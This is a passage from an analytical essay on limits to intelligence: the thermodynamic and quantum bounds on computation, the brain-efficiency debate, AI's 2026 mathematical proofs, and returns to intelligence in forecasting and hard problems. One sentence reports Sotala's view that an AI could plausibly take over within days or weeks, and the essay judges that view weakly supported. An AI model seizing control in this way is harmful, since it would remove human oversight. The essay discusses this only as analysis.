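1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

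A brain or computer running on 20 watts at that temperature can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

To compare this with Carlsmith's estimate, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Carlsmith's figure for today's multiplier circuits implies that they erase several hundred bits per operation.

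| Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts | Multiple of Carlsmith's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^21 | 7 million |
| 10 | 7 × 10^20 | 700,000 |
| About 700 | 10^19 | 10,000 |

Other assumptions can put the brain close to the limit or extremely far from it, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is settled physics but the number of erasures that thinking requires is a guess. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain spends only 1.26 times the minimum energy on computing and communication. That figure assumes that a brain does 6 × 10^18 operations a second, well above Carlsmith's range, and that each one erases 128 bits. Sandberg considers the possibility that each spike loses only about one bit. The whole brain would then lose about 10^11 bits a second, for which the minimum power is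 about 3 × 10^−10 watts. The brain's actual 20 watts would be some 70 billion times that.

A computer could also avoid most erasures. A circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, because its input can always be worked out from its output, so in principle it need not produce any heat. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. This is difficult in practice because a reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results or carefully undo them, and correcting errors caused by noise still means erasing bits. Cooling an ordinary computer also reduces the energy needed for each erasure, but on Earth a refrigerator needs at least as much energy as the computer saves.

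Lloyd's own limit is far higher, because it concerns how fast matter can change state and not how much heat it gives off. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* can perform at most

2*E* / πħ

elementary steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as energy, *E* would be *mc*², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second. To get there, the machine would have to put into its calculations as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases, all inside one litre, while keeping every particle under control. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee" anyone will ever reach such limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats even the much lower limits based on erasure as "conceptual yardsticks" far beyond current hardware.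 Both kinds of limit exclude some machines, but they can't tell us which of the remaining ones anybody could build.

### Is the brain already close to the practical limit?

Cannell argues that hardly any of the apparent room for improvement over the brain is usable. The chance that a switch makes an error is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. A switch that used only *kT* ln 2 would therefore be wrong half the time, and one that fails once in 500 million uses needs about 20*kT*.

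Wires also use energy, and the brain has about a million kilometres of them. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny switches, each a nanometre long, and counts the energy every switch uses when a bit passes. At 10 bits a second this comes to about a watt. He estimates that the synapses use another 0.1 to 1 watt. He thinks they multiply signals with a precision of up to about 8 bits and need some 100,000 charged particles each time. The total is within a factor of ten or so of what the brain uses. If Cannell is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains in efficiency by the time their machines match the brain, which makes a sudden leap far beyond it less likely.

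In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky doubted the result because some 10,000 molecules carry each spike across a synapse and the cell then has to pump them back. He could not see how such a process could be within even a factor of a thousand of the minimum energy. Cannell answered that besides passing on a yes or no, a synapse stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it. That answer is reasonable if thinking needs so much precision at each synapse, but nobody has shown that it does.

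Cannell's argument about wires is weaker. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes replies that physics sets no minimum energy per millimetre for sending a bit. Chips lose so much energy in their wires because the wires run at the same voltage as the transistors, around 500 millivolts, when less than one millivolt would carry the signal. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use up to a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes knows of several ways to avoid this, but all are hard to manufacture and he doesn't expect any of them soon.

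Another participant offered a coaxial cable as a counterexample. According to the calculation in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the cable can carry a bit using about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre, roughly 200 times less than Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. At about two centimetres across, it is too thick to use inside a chip, but a true physical limit would apply to it too. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell, became much more sceptical, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

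Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, had earlier interviewed physicists who also expected the brain to be far from the limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near as efficiently as Landauer's principle allows. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says much the same about nerve fibres, although he thinks some processes in cells, such as building proteins, are very efficient.

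Even if Cannell were right about the physics, a machine doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. Byrnes points out that a machine using a thousand times as much power would still cost less to run than a worker on the minimum wage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compares this to airliners, which have plenty of fuel and cross the Atlantic sooner than birds, even though birds may fly further on each calorie.

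Cannell accepts that human labour costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy it takes, but he thinks efficiency matters for robots and for the number of minds the world could support. He calculates that 5 terawatts, more than the world's power stations produce, could run only 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. That would limit the collective advantage, though 250 million minds that never slept would still be a very large workforce.

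### How many workers could one data centre run?

Sharma describes a large data centre as one that uses a few hundred megawatts. Suppose it uses 300. Cooling and other overheads take some of the power, and dividing by 1.3, a typical allowance, leaves about 230 megawatts for computing. At 10^12 operations per joule, the data centre can perform

2.3 × 10^8 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^20 operations a second.

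If a human-speed worker needs 10^15 operations a second, there is enough computing power for 230,000 of them. Working all 168 hours of the week, they could put in as many hours as nearly a million full-time human workers.

| Assumption | Human-speed workers |
|---|---|
| Each needs 10^13 operations a second | 23 million |
| Each needs 10^15 | 230,000 |
| Each needs 10^17 | 2,300 |
| Each needs its own brain-sized memory of 59 terabytes | about 560 |

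The last row assumes that each chip uses 2 kilowatts and holds 0.288 terabytes, which gives the data centre about 115,000 chips and 33,000 terabytes of memory. Memory then limits the number of workers much more than computing power does. But if the workers are copies of one mind, they can share most of their memory, and the number could rise to hundreds of thousands again, far more than if each worker were a different mind.

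Counting words gives a higher estimate. At 6 joules per word, the data centre could produce words as fast as 11 million people talking at once, and Olin-Ammentorp's figures suggest that many language models use less energy per word. But a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives a short answer, so this doesn't mean the data centre could do the work of 11 million competent workers.

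The owners might prefer fewer, faster workers. In principle, the same computing power could run 23 workers at 10,000 times human speed instead of 230,000 at normal speed. Present chips couldn't do this with a brain-sized network, because of the memory problem Cannell describes.

Sharma estimates that AI accounted for 5 to 30 per cent of the computing in the world's data centres in 2024. If each human-speed worker needs 10^15 operations a second, that would have supported 2 to 11 million workers, or at most little more than a thousandth of the world's population. Altman's forecast that most intellectual capacity could be inside data centres by the end of 2028 therefore depends on enormous growth in computing, a much lower estimate of the brain's operations per second, or software that gets more out of each operation than a brain does.

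### How much could hardware and software still improve?

The nearest limit is on current chip technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the maximum at about 4.7 × 10^15 very low-precision operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than that year's chips. If efficiency in actual use rose by the same factor, the 300-megawatt data centre could run 46 million human-speed workers instead of 230,000.

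The research organisation Forethought has estimated, in what it calls a rough research note, how much room is left to improve chips, make more of them and improve software. It measures all three by effective compute, the amount of computation that today's methods would need to get the same result.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better chips, up to the cost of erasing bits | about 3 million times |
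| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching the Earth | about 300,000 times |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's light | a further billion times |
| Better software | about a trillion times |

The estimate for chips is the most secure, since it follows from Landauer's principle and an assumed 10 erasures per operation. Reversible computing could raise it.

Software has the largest estimate of any single source except the Sun's full output, and the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. Before GPT-6 existed, it guessed that training the model would take 10^29. If operations were equally useful in both, people would learn about 100,000 times as efficiently as the model. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10 for possible improvements on the brain, because people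 spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The middle of the resulting range is 10^12. But Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a hundredfold either side of 10^15 operations a second, so the estimate could be anywhere from 10^7 to 10^17 even if Forethought is right about everything else.

Multiplying the increases for chips, sunlight on Earth and software gives a factor of about 10^23, or 10^32 with all the Sun's light. These factors measure computation, not how much more a mind could achieve with it or whether anyone would ever build so much. A system that used all the Sun's light would have to work more like a civilisation of many minds than one fast mind, because a signal takes over 16 minutes to cross a ring of machines as wide as the Earth's orbit. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster than people would experience that as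 a wait of nearly four months.

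## Could a future mind understand things that people never could?

Physics allows minds far faster and larger than ours, but speed and size are differences of degree. People might still be able to understand everything such a mind knew, given enough time and good explanations. But the largest possible gap could instead be a difference in kind, where the mind would understand truths that no person ever could, much as no amount of schooling would teach algebra to a mouse.

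People who expect future minds to differ from ours only in degree usually rely on universality, the claim that a mind able to carry out any computation can in principle understand anything that can be understood. The physicist David Deutsch defends a strong version of this claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

### The argument from universality

In outline, the argument is:

1. A person with a pen, enough paper and enough time can carry out any computation.
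2. Understanding something is a kind of computation, whichever mind does it.
3. So a person could carry out the computation by which any other mind understands something.
4. So people could understand anything that any mind can, unless they ran out of time or memory.

Deutsch adds that computers can supply the speed and memory that people lack. He thinks that saying humans could never explain some part of the world is no better than calling that part supernatural.

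The claim that a person can carry out any computation is the safest part of the argument. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he started from a clerk who reads a symbol, looks up a rule, writes another symbol and moves on. Some very simple machines that work this way can imitate any other computer, given enough time and paper. In practice, the clerk is far too slow. If a mind performs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, a clerk doing one a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought.

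It is less certain that understanding is a computation. If brains obey the known laws of physics, a large enough computer could presumably simulate one, including whatever the brain does when it understands something. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that mathematicians can see truths that no program could prove. Few experts accept this argument. If Penrose were right, people would have an advantage over computers.

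The weakest step is the one from carrying out a computation to understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything either. The best-known reply is that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even though the person doesn't.

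Even if that reply shows that computers can understand, it doesn't support the argument from universality. If the rule book described a future mind, a person could spend millions of years working through it by hand, and the understanding would still belong to that mind, not to the person.

In ordinary mathematics, people can also feel sure of every step of a proof without understanding the result. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof as a new graduate student in 1985. He felt sure of every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to offer. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

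Universality in Turing's sense is also very common. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have had it, given enough memory, without understanding anything. Some defenders therefore say that people are special because they have a universal ability to learn, which depends on how the brain works and not just on what it could compute. But people differ greatly in what they manage to learn. If everyone is a universal learner, the term covers both a great physicist and someone who never masters fractions after years of lessons. If only some people are, there must be a dividing line among humans, which makes it easier to imagine another one above us. A defender can answer that struggling students lack time, interest or good teaching, but nobody can test this properly because no student has had unlimited time.

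Another version of the argument holds that people can express any thought because they can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences. But an unlimited number of sentences need not cover every thought. Ordinary counting numerals, for example, can express any whole number but not a half. People invented fractions when they needed them, which suggests that they can extend their languages too, but it doesn't show that they could think of every extension another mind might use.

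### Arguments longer than a lifetime

Even if the argument works, the exception for time and memory may cover a great deal. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives an idea of the scale. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who studied one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

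17,400,000 / (60 × 2,000) = 145 years.

A thousand people could split up the proof and read it in about seven weeks, but each would know only a thousandth of it.

Lean code includes many details that a mathematician would skip, so a version written for people may be far shorter. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to produce one. Some proofs may have no short version. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to find out whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers fitting the formula *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The full proof filled 200 terabytes, and reading it at an ordinary speed, without sleep, would take a person roughly 250,000 years. Perhaps a mind with an enormous memory would immediately see why 7,825 is the limit. Or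 perhaps there is no reason beyond the huge list of cases, and such a mind would simply check them faster.

Working memory is a separate limit, because some ideas require a person to consider several things at once. Most people can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind, but they can remember more by grouping items into familiar patterns. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master looked at a position for five seconds and then put about 16 pieces back in the right places, while a beginner managed about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

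People can handle a complicated idea if it breaks down into patterns they can learn one by one. Notes and diagrams help too, but some ideas may not break down this way. A person might never understand an idea with 50 parts that each make sense only in light of all the others, however long they studied it. Nobody has found a clear example, but it is hard to know how such an idea would appear to someone who couldn't understand it.

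### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that people can never understand some truths. In a 1989 article he called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat in a maze. The rat can learn to turn right at every second junction, but however long it practices, it can't learn to turn right at every junction whose number is prime, because it has no concept of a prime number and no means of acquiring one.

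McGinn applies the idea to consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences. But people know their experiences only through introspection, where they can't observe neurons, and they know the brain only through their senses, with which they can't observe experiences. He concludes that people cannot form a concept that connects the two. A mind built differently might understand the explanation easily.

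Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, replied that the comparison with animals fails because an animal can't understand the question either. A rat doesn't wonder which junctions are prime, and Conitzer's ants could not have asked what a farm was. People can state the problem of consciousness precisely enough to argue about it for centuries. This difference makes a total failure to understand less likely wherever people can ask a clear question.

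This reply is not decisive, however. A child of four can ask why the sky is blue years before being able to follow the answer, and an adult might be in the same position permanently. The reply also doesn't address questions that people can't state. Nobody could give an example of such a question, so the lack of examples isn't evidence that there are none. McGinn's own case is weak for a different reason. Introspection and the senses never showed anyone an electron either, but physicists formed that concept by inventing and testing theories.

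A simpler candidate for a truth closed to people is what another creature's experience is like. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people could learn everything about a bat's sonar without knowing how it feels to be a bat. A future mind with new senses might likewise have experiences that people could only describe from outside. Whether people would then be missing a truth is disputed, but this need not create much of a gap in capability, since a colour-blind physicist can still design a camera.

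Some limits also apply to every computer. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a program with *n* states can run on a certain simple machine before stopping. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but no program can work out BB(*n*) for every *n*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that Elliot Glazer has shown that even the value of BB(230) can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A future computer would face the same limits, so truths like this don't in themselves give it an advantage over people. It might come up with better axioms, but it could then share them with people.

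### Did people understand the proofs of 2026?

The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 offer a rare chance to see what people do with results they could not find themselves. The evidence so far mostly favours a difference of degree between human and future minds.

| Result | What people had managed |
|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Explained most of it within a day |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Posted two simpler proofs within days |
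| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Experts had understood it and written an introduction within days of the announcement |
| Unique Games conjecture | Specialists could lecture on it after about three weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | No full human explanation after two weeks |

The Jacobian counterexample was the easiest to check. The formula takes three numbers and returns three. It always keeps neighbouring points apart, but it sends the distant points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, which anyone can confirm by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had a computer check the formula on 20 July, the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Nobody could tell from the formula why it worked. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), published the next day, Terence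 Tao counts 1,299 terms that have to cancel, far more than the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of that degree.

Tao's post then makes most of the miracle look natural. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic has three roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But a small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root came from which factor. The counterexample needs this behaviour, in which nearby inputs give different outputs but some distant inputs give the same one. The last step is to show that a suitable set of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich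 and Nguyen) explains which combinations of variables appear in the original formula, but not their coefficients.

OpenAI used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles need exponentially growing time to solve. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's inventors, found OpenAI's first write-up completely unreadable, so he and two colleagues helped produce a clearer version before publication (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted simpler proofs within days, giving up some of the algorithm's speed to make the ideas easier to follow. Within four weeks, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

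The Unique Games proof shows that a first impression of strangeness can be misleading. The proof concerns how hard it is to find even rough solutions to certain systems of equations, a problem Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages from the night the proof was released, in which she compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics and called its central construction "alien craziness". She then spent nearly all her time for several weeks studying it with leading specialists and the AI model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks and could describe the construction as a known code, the Hadamard code, combined with a test for noise.

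Experts do not always understand proofs in their own field. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he had not yet understood the proof of the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Other experts had understood it, and four of them had written an introduction to it. Fortnow points out that such failures were common before AI too, and that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs by people. An expert's failure to follow a machine's proof is therefore weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding.

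All of these results answered questions that people had asked, and the models had learned from human mathematics. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recognised that one AI proof started where his 2016 paper had stopped, then used new techniques to get past the limits of his method. Proofs that build so heavily on human work should be among the easiest for people to follow. A machine that had developed its own mathematics and chosen its own questions would be a harder test of human understanding.

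### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess offers a small-scale test of that kind. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong players did not already know, and to teach them to people.

Researchers looked for patterns of activity in the neural network of the chess program AlphaZero that went with choosing one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. For each remaining pattern, they collected positions in which it mattered. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, with no explanation of the ideas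 in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, and their average score rose from about 24 per cent to 46 per cent. The evidence is thin. Each score comes from only a dozen or so positions, so some of the gain could be luck, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some could be the effect of practice. Still, the result suggests people can pick up at least some ideas from a mind that learned nothing from humans.

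The study by Schut and colleagues can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers discarded patterns that a weaker program couldn't learn, and those are the ones most likely to be beyond people. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the moves. They may have needed longer to study, or may have learned only a rough version of each idea.

### What would show a difference in kind?

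People might fail to understand a machine's results only because the results were badly explained, very long or not worth anyone's time. A serious attempt to teach people one idea that the machine plainly uses with success would give better evidence of whether they could ever understand it. The students would be able and well paid, and they would have years to study, with notes, computers and the best explanations the machine could give. The test would use new cases so that they couldn't pass by memorising answers, and it would also need to stop them from simply following the machine's procedure, as Searle's person follows the rule book.

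The most informative result would be how the students' scores changed over time. Suppose guessing earns 20 per cent. If students scored 25 per cent after one year, 30 after two and 35 after four, the idea would be very hard for them but not impossible to learn. If they still scored 20 per cent after ten years, and so did every other group, their failure would begin to resemble that of Chomsky's rat. The case would be stronger if a machine with no more speed or memory than a person learned the idea easily, because a lack of speed or memory could not then explain the students' failure.

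Nobody has run such a test, and even ten years without progress would not settle the question, because a better explanation might come later. The evidence from 2026 gives no sign of a difference in kind, but it covers only a few months of mathematics and one board game.

In practice, the distinction between what people could never understand and what would take them too long to learn may matter less than it seems to. Nobody would live long enough to learn an idea that took 10,000 years, even if people were capable of understanding it. So even if universality is true, and people can in principle understand anything another mind can, the capability gap could still be enormous, because universality sets no limit on how much faster another mind could learn the same things.

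## How much more can a mind achieve by being more intelligent?

A mind that thinks far better than people may get only slightly better results. In January 2020 the biotechnology company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. Testing the vaccine, preparing to manufacture it and getting emergency approval in the United States took another eleven months, so a mind able to design the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days.

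Returns to intelligence are how much a mind's results improve when it is more intelligent and everything else stays the same. They are low if a task has a low performance ceiling, as noughts and crosses does, or if most of the work is waiting for something that thinking can't speed up.

### Why chaos is so hard to outthink

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error about the present grows into a large error about the future. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the error is 0.1 degrees at the start, it will be 0.2 after one day, 0.4 after two and 3.2 after five. With a starting error *e* and a largest tolerable error *E*, the forecast stays useful for

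log₂(*E* / *e*) days.

Each extra day of forecasting requires halving the starting error, so ten extra days require measurements about a thousand times as accurate. If the errors are random, forecasters can halve them by averaging four times as many readings. Ten extra days would then take about a million times as many readings.

A more intelligent forecaster could build a better weather model or choose better places for the instruments, but errors in the starting data would still grow and limit how far ahead it could forecast. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days. They put the ultimate limit at roughly two weeks, because errors in small features such as single thunderstorms grow especially fast.

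The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction also limit how intelligent anything can usefully be. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016), Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

### Sotala on experts and superforecasters

Sotala starts from research on human expertise. A novice firefighter has to reason through the options, while an experienced one recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to do. If the fire is unfamiliar, the expert imagines how it started and how each action might turn out. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these imagined sequences usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Sotala suggests that a machine with a larger working memory could handle far more causes and steps, and could research several parts of a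 question at once.

People become experts only where there are regularities to learn and they get clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become experts, but stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't. On some questions there may be almost nothing to learn. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Klein and Daniel Kahneman think such forecasting is impossible, pointing out that the twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

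People do much better over shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a research contest that Tetlock helped to run from 2011, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The organisers called the best of them superforecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the contest's Brier score is

2(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.5. The last column gives the probability that would earn the same score if a forecaster gave it to the right answer every time.

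| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Some of the first-year lead was luck, since the organisers picked the superforecasters for their good results that year. The second year also had different questions, which may have been easier. A more telling result, which Sotala cites, is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. The other participants must have been well short of the limit of what can be predicted, because a moderate advantage in skill let superforecasters predict three times as far ahead.

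Sotala also argues that it would be a coincidence if people were near the point where extra intelligence stops being useful. The width of the birth canal and the energy that brain tissue uses restrict the size of human brains, and neither is related to that point. Within the human range, at least, the benefits seem to continue to the top. Among children in the top 1 per cent for ability in a long American study, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. Among children whose ability was one in 10,000, the figure was 19 per cent. However, a patent goes to whoever is first, so these figures may exaggerate how much more the most able people contribute.

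Sotala concludes that an AI could not plan for every possibility in advance, but could react to surprises better than people can, much as a strong player adapts during a game. This is a good answer to the argument that chaos prevents machines from being far ahead of us. Sotala also considers it plausible that an AI could take over within days or weeks. That claim has much less support, since it rests mainly on the lack of any known minimum time for a takeover.

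### Did people and machines tie in 2026 because of a ceiling?

AI systems have now roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. If the bots gave a probability *b* to what happened and the professionals gave *p*, the bots' score for the question is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*).

A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for each season. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer if the professionals had assigned it 50 per cent.

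| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer result was a statistical tie. The p-value Wilson reports implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team may still have been somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

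Two forecasters can tie because they are equally skilled or because neither can do any better. If every question were about a fair coin, a genius and a child who both said 50 per cent would tie. But two teams close to the best possible forecasts should also give nearly the same forecast on each question, and these teams did not. Metaculus's spring results imply that the scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, equivalent to one team saying 50 per cent and the other 60. A few large disagreements may account for much of that, but on those questions at least one team must have been well short of the best possible forecast.

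Forecasters can also tie because they rely on the same information. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Half the test's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants see the current market price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the prices entrants had seen and found that 442 did clearly worse than the price and none did clearly better. The test's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it.

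Market prices may be close to the ceiling on these questions, though perhaps not on all questions. For example, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the company's forecasters put the chance of an American interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100 per cent while markets were in the low 90s. Good Judgment sells such forecasts, and one correct prediction is weak evidence. The company's better point is that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone. The AI systems have kept improving since then.

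Nobody knows the best possible score on real forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that we can only compare forecasters with one another. If bots stayed level with professional forecasters for years while AI kept improving at everything else, the most likely explanation would be that both had reached the same ceiling. So far there is little sign of this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Bots later took the first two places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

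### Problems that seemed too hard for any mind

Computer scientists have proposed another kind of limit, on problems that take too many steps to solve. One example, called 3-SAT, involves a set of switches and a long list of rules such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 70 is on". The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches, there are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. A machine that checked 10^15 a second would need 40 million years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would need only 40 years, but adding 20 switches would bring that back to 40 million.

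Extra speed therefore helps as little with these problems as better thermometers help with predicting a chaotic system. A better method can help far more. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest tour of 20 cities from a given starting city has about 10^17 possible orders to consider, but a method published in 1962 finds the best one in roughly 4 × 10^8 steps. How far a more intelligent mind could surpass humans on such problems depends on how many better methods are still undiscovered.

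Hardness conjectures are claims that no method much better than the known ones exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of switches. If that were true, adding enough switches would defeat any mind, however intelligent. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that can even count all the settings that work. In OpenAI's version, the exponent grows in proportion to

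*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which is only slightly slower than *n* itself.

The refutation doesn't change which puzzles anyone can solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. According to Computational Complexity, the method also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem.

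A common reason for believing that a problem has no faster method of solution is that many people have looked for one and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note, written about two years earlier, on why experts believed several hardness conjectures. The note lists this reason first for each conjecture, though it also says that such failures aren't mathematical evidence. They may only reflect the limits of the people who tried.

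Other limits on what a mind can compute are now firmer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up many products. The proofs show that if a general method for calculating the permanent uses only additions and multiplications, no fixed power of the table's width can bound the number of steps it needs for tables of every size. Because this is a theorem, a superintelligence using such a method would face the same limit.

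P versus NP, the most famous question of this kind, is still open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. This equivalence is a better reason to doubt that a fast method exists than a history of failed attempts is.

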